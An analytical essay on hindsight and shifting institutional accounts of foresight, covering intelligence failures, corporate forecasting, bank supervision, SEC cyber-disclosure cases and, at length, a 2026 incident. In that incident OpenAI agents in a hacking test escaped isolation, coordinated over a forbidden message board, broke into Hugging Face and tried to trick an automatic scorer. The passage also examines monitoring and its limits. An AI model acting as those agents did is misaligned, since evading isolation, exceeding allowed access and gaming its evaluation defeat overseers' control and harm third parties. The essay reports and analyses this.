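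David Barrett and Max Holland argue in *Blind over Cuba* (2012) that the administration's own decision was the main cause of the gap in U-2 coverage. One U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on August 30, and China had shot down another, flown by a Taiwanese pilot, a few days later. At a meeting on September 10, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba because he feared another incident. The CIA replaced its planned flights with shorter ones that mostly stayed near the edge of the island or crossed it quickly. A CIA memo on that meeting survives, but an official wrote it in March 1963, when the gap was already controversial. The flight records are better evidence because they show where the aircraft went.

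Bad weather did contribute. Clouds ruined the photographs from one September flight and postponed others. The official story was therefore false mainly in what it left out. Even so, the planned flights might not have found the missiles much earlier. The Soviets had barely begun to build the sites in mid-September, so a plane that crossed western Cuba then might have photographed nothing recognisable.

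### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American and British officials have often described their warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, as an intelligence success. This claim is easy to check because many of the warnings were public. On February 17 the British defence ministry published a map of the routes Russian forces might take. On February 18 President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and that the attack would come within days and target Kyiv.

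Biden's statement meets every requirement for a prediction. It named the event, the target and the period, and he would have been proved wrong if the week had passed without an attack. It was also more than a lucky guess about a country that often threatens its neighbours, because many European governments and Ukraine's president publicly doubted that a full invasion was imminent. There had been at least one false alarm, when press reports named February 16 as a possible date and that day passed without an attack. This slightly weakens the claim to have known the timing, but not the claim to have predicted the invasion.

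The American forecasts of how the invasion would go were much less accurate. In early February, according to press accounts of closed briefings, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. Ukrainian forces held the city, and the Russians withdrew from the area around it at the end of March. The 72-hour figure comes from leaks, not a published estimate, and "could" allows for other outcomes, but officials have admitted the underlying mistake. Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment.

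Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, also separated the two forecasts in her testimony that month. She said the agencies had expected Putin to underestimate Ukrainian resistance but had done less well at predicting his army's problems. An official who says only that "we got Ukraine right" lets the successful forecast of the invasion obscure the unsuccessful one of the war.

### When the inquiry has the hindsight

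Investigators can make the opposite mistake and judge an event more foreseeable than it was, as Heuer warned. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 acknowledged this danger in its 2004 report, writing that it had "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight". It compared what happened to a brightly lit path that leaves everything around it in deeper shadow, and cited Roberta Wohlstetter's work on Pearl Harbor. It also warned that as more documents become available, the facts become clearer but the uncertainty of the time becomes harder to imagine.

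The 9/11 Commission concluded that the attacks "were a shock, but they should not have come as a surprise". Officials had ample reason to expect another al-Qaeda attack of some kind, because the group had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000, and its leader, Osama bin Laden, had openly called for the killing of Americans. They had far less reason to expect 19 men to hijack four airliners that September and fly them into buildings. The commission's conclusion is fairer as a judgment about the general threat than about the specific plot, but a reader could easily take it to cover both.

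The best-known document in the report is an item in the president's daily brief of August 6, 2001, headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Read alone, it looks like a warning that anyone should have acted on. The commission added some context. The item was the 36th about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the daily brief that year, which makes it look less exceptional, but it was the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States, which makes it look more so. Neither fact indicated where, when or how al-Qaeda would strike.

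The commission also identified several occasions when officials might have disrupted the plot, including one when the CIA failed to put two future hijackers on a watchlist promptly. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner objected in a 2004 review that the report made the attacks look more preventable than they were, and argued that governments find it very hard to act against a kind of attack that has never happened. His objection is weaker against the watchlist failure than against the idea that officials should have imagined this particular plot. The CIA knew in early 2000 that one of the men held an American visa, and did not need to foresee the plot to see that he was dangerous. The commission did not claim that acting on any of these occasions would have prevented the attacks, since the plotters were flexible and might have found another way.

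## Company and regulator accounts of what they foresaw

Few companies write forecasts as regularly as the CIA does, so outsiders often have to ask managers afterwards what they had expected. Two studies have compared what managers remembered with what they had said earlier.

### Managers' memories of their own plans

In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. The two descriptions disagreed in 58% of cases. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden suggested that the executives either remembered poorly or wanted to present their past conduct favourably.

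Some of the 58% may not have forgotten their strategies. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that such recollections are usable if the measure is reliable enough. For example, if a quarter of the executives would have described their current strategy differently had Golden asked again the next morning, their answers would have added to the disagreement even though they had forgotten nothing.

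*An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (Cassar and Craig, 2009) used an American survey that followed people trying to start a business, and compared what 198 founders who gave up had predicted with what they later remembered predicting. While still working on their ventures, they put the chance of the business operating in five years' time at 77.3% on average. After giving up, they remembered putting its chance of becoming an operating business at 58.8%. The median fell from 80% to 50%. Individual memories were off by about 30 points on average, some too high and others too low. The shift was significantly smaller among founders with postgraduate education, but age and business experience made no significant difference.

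The two questions asked about different outcomes and different times. A business operating in five years must have started operating at some point, so a consistent founder should have given the second question the higher figure, which makes the drop more striking. But the second question asked about the day the founder first got involved, which was before the first interview, so founders who had become more confident in between could have accurately remembered a lower estimate. The median of 50% also suggests that some founders remembered no figure and answered "fifty-fifty".

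If the shift is real, these founders remembered having more doubt than they had felt, even though they were largely responsible for the ventures that failed. Players who lost heavily in the stock market game did the opposite. Cassar and Craig worry that founders who forget their overconfidence will not correct it, and 86% of the founders thought their next venture would have a better chance.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

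In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and some of its allies. Oil prices quadrupled. Royal Dutch/Shell, an Anglo-Dutch oil company, became famous for having foreseen the crisis. A strategy+business profile of Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team, credits scenario planning with alerting the company's managing directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union.

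A scenario is a plausible story about the future. Planners usually write several that contradict each other, so after almost any event they can find one that fits. To claim that they predicted the event, they need to show that they had thought that scenario more likely than the others.

Wack argues in *Scenarios* (1985) that Shell's planners foresaw the 1973 oil crisis. In September 1972 they showed top management six scenarios. Three began with a disruption of oil supplies, which the planners considered the most likely outcome. They wrote the other three largely to show managers what would have to happen for supplies to remain sufficient. One of these required what the planners called three miracles: huge discoveries of oil in every region at once, producers happy to use up their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no wars or accidents. Wack writes that by 1973 the planners did not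 know when the disruption would come or how far prices would rise, but "we knew it would happen."

That sentence is a recollection from 12 years later, but documents support much of it. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government archives, describes Wack warning senior managers in September 1972 of an imminent "major discontinuity" in the oil market. In October 1973, shortly before the embargo, Wack and his colleagues were visiting governments to persuade them that a crisis was likely. They would hardly have done this if they had considered a crisis only one of six possibilities.

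Their forecast was less accurate about timing and cause. They expected the disruption around 1975, when the oil companies and the producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. They also expected producers to hold back oil mainly out of economic interest, whereas the embargo was a response to a war. Turnbull overstates the forecast in his abstract, where he writes that in the late 1960s Shell predicted an embargo. The study he describes from those years suggested only that producers were becoming more assertive and might nationalise their oil.

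Turnbull notes that oil companies besides Shell warned governments of shortages, and Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study that forecast that producers would constrain supply. Shell's warning is less remarkable given these other forecasts, but that doesn't make it less genuine.

The claims grew after the event. Fosbrook's doctoral dissertation, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), compares the famous story of Wack as a visionary with two articles that Shell insiders published in 1979 and 1980. The articles presented scenarios as a way of coping with uncertainty and did not mention Wack. According to Fosbrook, the story came mainly from the journalist Art Kleiner, who wrote the strategy+business profile and ghostwrote books for two other former Shell planners. Versions of the story that appear in different places may therefore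 all come from Kleiner. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, likewise describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios, and argues that a company history by historians on Shell's payroll helped turn them into a brand.

Other former insiders have been more modest. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the planners had "to some extent envisioned" the crises of the 1970s, and that Shell's scenarios had never really been about predicting the future. Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) begins by stating that nobody can foresee the future with certainty. Fosbrook understates what the planners foresaw by concluding that the scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the oil crises, since Wack's September 1972 presentation did anticipate a supply disruption.

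Two of the diagrams used to illustrate the story come from documents written after the crisis began. Turnbull illustrates the 1972 presentation with a drawing from an October 1974 Shell document, published a year after the embargo began. Fosbrook's copy of a diagram that Shell's directors reportedly saw in 1973 comes from Wack's 1985 article. The originals may have been identical, but they would be needed to confirm what the directors saw before the crisis.

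It is harder to establish whether Shell acted on the warning. Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentation no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really preparing for a disruption. Yet Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. To test this, a researcher would need to know when managers made each decision, what reasons they gave and what rival companies did with their refineries. Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts influenced the company, while Fosbrook quotes Wilkinson and Kupers calling the evidence of a direct link to strategy "circumstantial, at best". Former Shell planners also donated and organised the main public collection of scenario papers. The public record therefore supports Shell's claim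 to have warned of a disruption, but it is not enough to establish how much money Shell made from the warning.

### What supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors' claims of foresight are easier to check than Shell's because supervisors send their criticisms to banks in dated letters. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on March 10, 2023, the day after worried customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit.

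The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own work on April 28. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. The Fed also released many of the supervisors' letters, which show that supervisors had criticised the bank on all the main points.

| Subject | Findings sent to the bank | Supervisors' rating when the bank failed |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity (having cash to meet withdrawals) | Six in November 2021 | Satisfactory |
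| Governance and risk management | Three in May 2022 | Less than satisfactory |
| Interest-rate risk | One in November 2022 | Satisfactory, with a downgrade planned |

The liquidity findings came closest to describing what went wrong. Supervisors criticised the bank's tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals and its plans for raising cash in an emergency. They did not predict a run, and their satisfactory rating suggests that they did not think one likely. They issued no finding about interest rate risk until four months before the failure, although the bank had exceeded its own limits for this risk on and off since 2017.

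Barr mostly avoided claiming more than this. He wrote that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities, and had not done enough to make the bank quickly fix the problems they did identify. In August 2022, for example, they began drafting a formal agreement to require fixes, but they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The supervisors therefore had a real warning but did not act on it enough. Saying only that "supervisors identified the weaknesses" gives them too much credit, because they knew of separate weaknesses but did not see how dangerous they were in combination.

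Barr also wrote that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. This is evidence that supervisors considered it unusually troubled. But the ten findings in the table make up at most a third of the 31, so the total is weak evidence of how clearly anyone foresaw a run.

Supervisors had many other banks to worry about. In a presentation on February 14, 2023, Fed staff told the Board of Governors that 722 banks had unrealised losses on their investments of more than half their capital. Only five American banks failed that year, and not all of them because of rising interest rates. The staff singled out Silicon Valley Bank for discussion, which is better evidence of concern than its presence on such a long list. Poor supervisory ratings are also common. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said in June 2025 that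 two-thirds of the largest financial institutions had been rated unsatisfactory in the first half of 2024, although most met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity.

Bowman had also objected in 2023 that a small internal team under a single governor had conducted the review, and she called for an independent one. Barr favoured stricter regulation, and he blamed the failure partly on looser rules that the Fed had adopted in 2019. His policy views could have influenced his explanation of why supervisors acted slowly, though they do not affect the dates or wording of the letters. The Fed's inspector general, who is more independent, also concluded in September 2023 that supervisors should have acted sooner and more forcefully.

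The bank's former chief executive, Greg Becker, claimed that its failure could not have been foreseen. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the bank had faced an unprecedented series of events, including the fastest rise in interest rates in decades, and that he did not believe any bank could have survived a run that large and fast. He may be right about the run, whose speed also surprised supervisors. His argument about interest rates is much weaker. According to the Fed's review, when the bank's own model showed in 2022 that it was taking too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the failed bank, sued Becker and 16 other former executives and directors, alleging that they had mismanaged it.

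### Known intrusions described as possible ones

Companies can also understate what they know by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. On October 22, 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with four companies over what they told investors about related intrusions. Unisys, an information technology company, agreed to pay $4 million, while Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast agreed to pay about $1 million each. None of the four admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

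According to the SEC, Unisys described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. A warning that hackers "could" break in may still be literally true after a company has been hacked, but investors will reasonably assume that no serious break-in has happened yet. Hindsight bias cannot explain Unisys's wording, because the company needed no foresight to report intrusions it had already discovered.

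The SEC charged all four companies with negligence and did not accuse Unisys of lying. It attributed Unisys's misleading statements partly to poor procedures for passing information from its security staff to the people who wrote its public reports. Such gaps can lead a company to deny publicly what some of its staff know. Based on the SEC's findings, Unisys is the clearest example of drift among these cases, but outsiders have to rely on the SEC's summary because the internal records remain private.

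The other three cases are less clear. Avaya told investors that the hackers had accessed a "limited number" of email messages, but the SEC found that the company knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Mimecast disclosed its intrusion but left out what kind of code the hackers had taken and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had accessed. It said it had made extensive disclosures in 2021 and believed it had followed the rules in force at the time. Check Point described cyber risks only in general terms. After the settlement, it said its investigation had found no evidence that anyone accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information. If so, the intrusion may not have mattered much to investors. The public record does not show whether the missing details would have changed an investor's decision.

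Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, accusing their colleagues of "playing Monday morning quarterback" by picking out immaterial details in hindsight. This is a fair objection to the Mimecast case, since a regulator who knows the full extent of an attack can easily find something the company left out. It is less persuasive against the Unisys case, because the SEC's complaint there concerned what the company knew when it made its statements.

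Courts have left the law unsettled. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's separate case against SolarWinds, including claims about its statements after the attack. He found that those claims relied on "hindsight and speculation". The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Investors had also sued Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, had already done so. The Supreme Court heard that case in November 2024 but dismissed it two weeks later without deciding when a company may describe a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. The dismissal allowed the investors' lawsuit to continue.

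## OpenAI's successive accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that can work on a task for long periods without supervision. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards so the results would show their full ability. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

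OpenAI described the incident in a post on July 21, updated the post on July 28 and 29, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and published a technical report and a second post on August 26. It already knew its agents were responsible when it prepared the first account, so hindsight is unlikely to explain the differences between the accounts. The differences more probably come from what investigators learned in the meantime and what OpenAI chose to disclose.

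### What happened and when OpenAI disclosed it

OpenAI's August 26 technical report contains the fullest chronology. The right-hand column below shows when OpenAI first made each item public.

| Date | Event | Disclosed by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | August 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | August 26 |
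| July 5–7 | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal software repository; they make repairs and testing resumes | August 5 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the break-in on July 16 | July 21 |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | August 5 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems | August 5 |
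| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | July 21 |

The table's information on the August 5 talk comes from Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which compiles a timeline from the video. Neither source includes the late-May observation or the June 27 alert.

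These two signals were easy to miss even in OpenAI's August 26 report, which describes both in its body but omits them from the table of key events at the end. The table does include the discoveries of July 5 and July 19. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, mentions the late-May observation but not the June 27 alert. Most entries in the report's table are dated by when an agent acted, which investigators worked out afterwards. For example, agents first posted on the message board on May 12, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone at OpenAI noticed that day.

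### The claim that OpenAI discovered the activity

In its July 21 post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence directly follows a description of how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would take it to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

The August report contradicts that reading. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security team, without outside help, to unusual activity on the company's own research systems. But OpenAI said that this activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in and that nothing at the time indicated a connection. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on July 16.

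The two companies together connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in, and that its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems.

On July 17, according to the report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in only as a worried customer, asking whether it was a victim. This is further evidence that OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. Willison dates the contact to July 16.

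The July statement was therefore true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems but misleading about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI partly corrected this impression in the rest of the post, where it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two teams made contact. Some of this got lost when others summarised the post. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* put OpenAI's discovery first, then Hugging Face's detection, then the contact between the teams, which makes it look as though OpenAI noticed first.

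OpenAI also had to clarify which models were involved. On July 21 it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a coming product. A week later it said the second was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Its president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile stressed to Fortune (2026) that the company had mentioned two models but spoken of "a combination", which left open whether others were involved. The August report gave the number of models as two.

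### The three earlier signals

OpenAI has not publicly identified the team that made the late-May observation, the exact date, or anyone the team told. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the observation was a warning that someone ignored or an oddity that nobody passed on.

On June 27, the monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software repository as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice in the report. The staff may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test, in which case tracing the alert to ExploitGym would have reassured them. But they had found that agents meant to be isolated were communicating with each other,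 and they could see that this was wrong without knowing what would happen two weeks later. Condemning their decision because of those later events would be outcome bias.

OpenAI took the July 5 incident much more seriously. Responders took the compromised repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's developer. According to Axios, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again early on July 8. The repairs suggest that responders were thinking mainly about a software flaw. Responders did less about the agents, which had already shown that they would look for a way out.

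### "With the benefit of hindsight"

In the August report, OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post it published the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have". With that wording, it conceded that it was at fault for not responding earlier, not just that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI was also franker in the post about weaknesses in its response to early warning signs, acknowledging that they had contributed to the incident, whereas in the report it wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

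OpenAI's lawyers would have had reason to prefer "could". The company's report states that outside lawyers took part in the response and that the security firm CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI days before the report appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These facts do not establish that a lawyer chose the word, and OpenAI published the more damaging version on the same day.

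Hindsight is a fair excuse for failing to predict the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody who saw an agent leave notes in a software repository in May could reasonably have foreseen that hundreds of agents would break into another company in July. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for failing to act on the forbidden internet access, which already broke the rules in May.

OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its monitoring tool raised in June, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly the June 27 alert stood out. It wrote that most of the cheating it sees from its models consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files, which suggests that staff were used to minor misbehaviour.

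In its report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents. The combination may well have been rare, but somebody at OpenAI could have known about each of these factors before July 8, even if nobody had put them together. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's own models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198.

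Journalists and outside researchers have sometimes made stronger claims about OpenAI's early signals than the company did. OpenAI conceded only that it could have responded earlier, but the headline of Constantin (2026) is *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The July 5 incident is a reason to doubt that an earlier response would have stopped the attack, because OpenAI did respond to that incident and the agents got out again within days.

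In September, an independent researcher reported that OpenAI's agents had tested Hugging Face's site for weaknesses as early as May 13. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he says that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the larger attack, and another outsider calls it a "clear warning sign". OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, though the researchers thought the activity went beyond what it had described. They may be right about the activity, but they were looking for traces of OpenAI's agents and already knew about the larger attack, so how easily they recognised the warning is weak evidence of how clear it would have been in May.

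### Whether OpenAI "knew"

Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company "knew as far back as late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI had written instead that "an internal team" had observed this. It added that during the response to the July 5 incident, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was.

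Both descriptions are defensible, but either one alone is misleading. Some employees had the information in May and at least partly understood it, but the published evidence does not show that anyone with authority to stop the tests understood the danger.

OpenAI's explanation is believable, since large organisations often fail to pass information between teams, but it does not fully account for what happened after the June 27 alert. By then, incident responders knew about the message board, as did the team that had seen it in May. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response still did not know it existed. The failure was therefore partly within the incident-response operation, and OpenAI has not explained how it happened.

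The accounts also differ on what responders understood on July 5. In describing the Black Hat talk, Axios reports that OpenAI "cleared the message board" after the outage, and Willison lists deleting the messages among OpenAI's repairs. Both descriptions suggest that OpenAI knew what it was deleting. But in its August post, OpenAI called the clearing a "side effect" of rebuilding the repository. The speakers may have said only that the messages disappeared, and listeners may have assumed this was deliberate. If the speakers did say that staff deleted the board on purpose, some responders knew about the board even if their leaders did not. The incident log from July 5 would probably settle the question.

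Top executives may have received a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a September 29 New York Times report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the Times, which viewed the messages, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

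These emails matter because they predate the incident and concern the same weakness that OpenAI later acknowledged. They do not show that anyone predicted agents would escape and attack another company, and their value as evidence depends on how many other security concerns employees raised in those months. But if the Times described the exchange accurately, executives knew that some employees considered the monitoring inadequate, so a failure to pass information upwards cannot be the whole explanation.

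### Would other safeguards have caught it?

In August, OpenAI made several claims about what would have detected the incident. In one section heading of its report, it states that the safeguards it uses in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". Its evidence covers three kinds of safeguard.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards detect and block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI reported that they would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is almost certainly true, but ExploitGym is meant to make models hack, so the safeguards would presumably flag the test even if every agent stayed where it was supposed to, which is why OpenAI had switched them off. An alarm from them would not have distinguished the incident from ordinary testing.

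OpenAI also gives the models in its products instructions and software tools that encourage them to stay within bounds. After the incident, it designed a test of how often models compromise infrastructure they are not supposed to touch. In what it called preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when models ran with this production setup. That would be a large improvement in prevention, but it does not show that anyone would have detected the agents. OpenAI wrote that the rate "can drop" by this much, which could describe either a typical result or the best one. In one passage it attributed the reduction to the ChatGPT setup, and in another it gave an equivalent figure for Codex, its coding product.

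The third safeguard is another model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI tested this model on some records of the incident and wrote in one part of the report that the model would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions" in each one. Elsewhere in the report, and in the post, OpenAI wrote only that the model would have flagged "a multitude" of them. OpenAI did not publish how many records it used, how it chose them, or how often the model flags harmless actions.

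OpenAI's most specific claim concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to both the report and the post, the monitoring system in use in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

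A competent monitor would have had a good chance of catching the agents, because they were often explicit about what they were doing. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking".

But OpenAI did not test the claim fairly. It disclosed in the post that, for its retrospective reviews, it had improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". It did not make clear how much the system in use in August had benefited from these improvements. If that system included them, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it. A fair test would use the monitor as it stood on July 7.

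OpenAI did not report a false alarm rate either. If it had run the monitor on 20,000 agents and wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would have been 200 false alarms. During the incident, genuine alarms might have outnumbered these, since about 1,200 agents used the message board. In an ordinary week, all 200 alarms would be false, and staff would still have to investigate each one. Without the actual rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the security team would still be paying close attention when an important alarm arrived.

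An alert also does not stop an attack by itself. On June 27, OpenAI's existing tools raised an alert, staff found the cause, and the test continued. The claim about monitoring therefore depends on what staff would have done after receiving the page. Under rules OpenAI has since adopted, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An early page might well have prevented the break-in if this rule had been in force, but under the June practices it might have led to the same advice as on June 27.

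### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents had done and written.

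The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had written that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions. The investigators concluded instead that the agents had already found a general way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's August post gave a similar explanation.

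None of this does much to show what OpenAI knew. The investigators focused mostly on events from July 7 to 13, which Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, calls the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope. The earlier incidents in training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards. In the published report, the scope starts on June 26, which would include the June 27 alert. Even so, a review of the agents' behaviour could not explain why staff let the test continue.

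The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. They therefore did not verify the late-May observation, the leaders' lack of awareness on July 5, or the claim that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's "key findings", but OpenAI did not say whether these included any of those three points.

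OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and its feedback led them to change some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful reassurance about what they studied, but it doesn't cover records outside their scope.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. It also says it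 remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dispute could make employees less willing to tell outsiders what they remember, as the three warned in a joint letter, but it is not evidence that the August accounts were wrong.

### The direction of the drift

In its first post, in July, OpenAI took too much credit for detecting the incident and left out signals it had received earlier, as its later report shows. It admitted more prior knowledge at Black Hat, where it disclosed that agents had been misusing its systems since May and that it had dealt with a related incident days before the attack. Three weeks later, it added that employees had noticed some of this in May and June.

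Some of this change is to be expected in an honest investigation. OpenAI published its first post the day after it discovered its role, called its findings preliminary and promised a fuller report. It then had to reconstruct months of activity by a very large number of agents. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours on the investigation by early August. Quite possibly, nobody who worked on the July post had heard of the late-May observation.

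This explanation works less well for the July 5 incident. OpenAI's responders had opened a formal security incident about the same software only 16 days before the first post. OpenAI discussed that software in both the post and the July 28 update, but mentioned the earlier compromise in neither. It may have wanted to establish first whether the two events were related, its lawyers may have advised caution, or it may have preferred not to look careless. Drafts of the first post would help distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI has not published them.

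OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the June 27 decision, which no outsider had reported and which is probably the most damaging fact in the August report. The main exception to this greater candour is OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. It stated with confidence what they would have caught, but did not publish how often they raise false alarms.

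## Other incident accounts by AI developers

OpenAI revised its account of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks. In 2025 it gave a new account of its cautious 2019 release of the language model GPT-2. Nothing went badly wrong with GPT-2, but the case is useful because OpenAI explained its decision publicly at the time.

### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from the internet, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019), OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news articles, spam and other harmful text. It released a much smaller version instead, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

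OpenAI described this differently in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. It wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. It argued that developers who expect such a leap can only practise for it by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave GPT-2 as its example.

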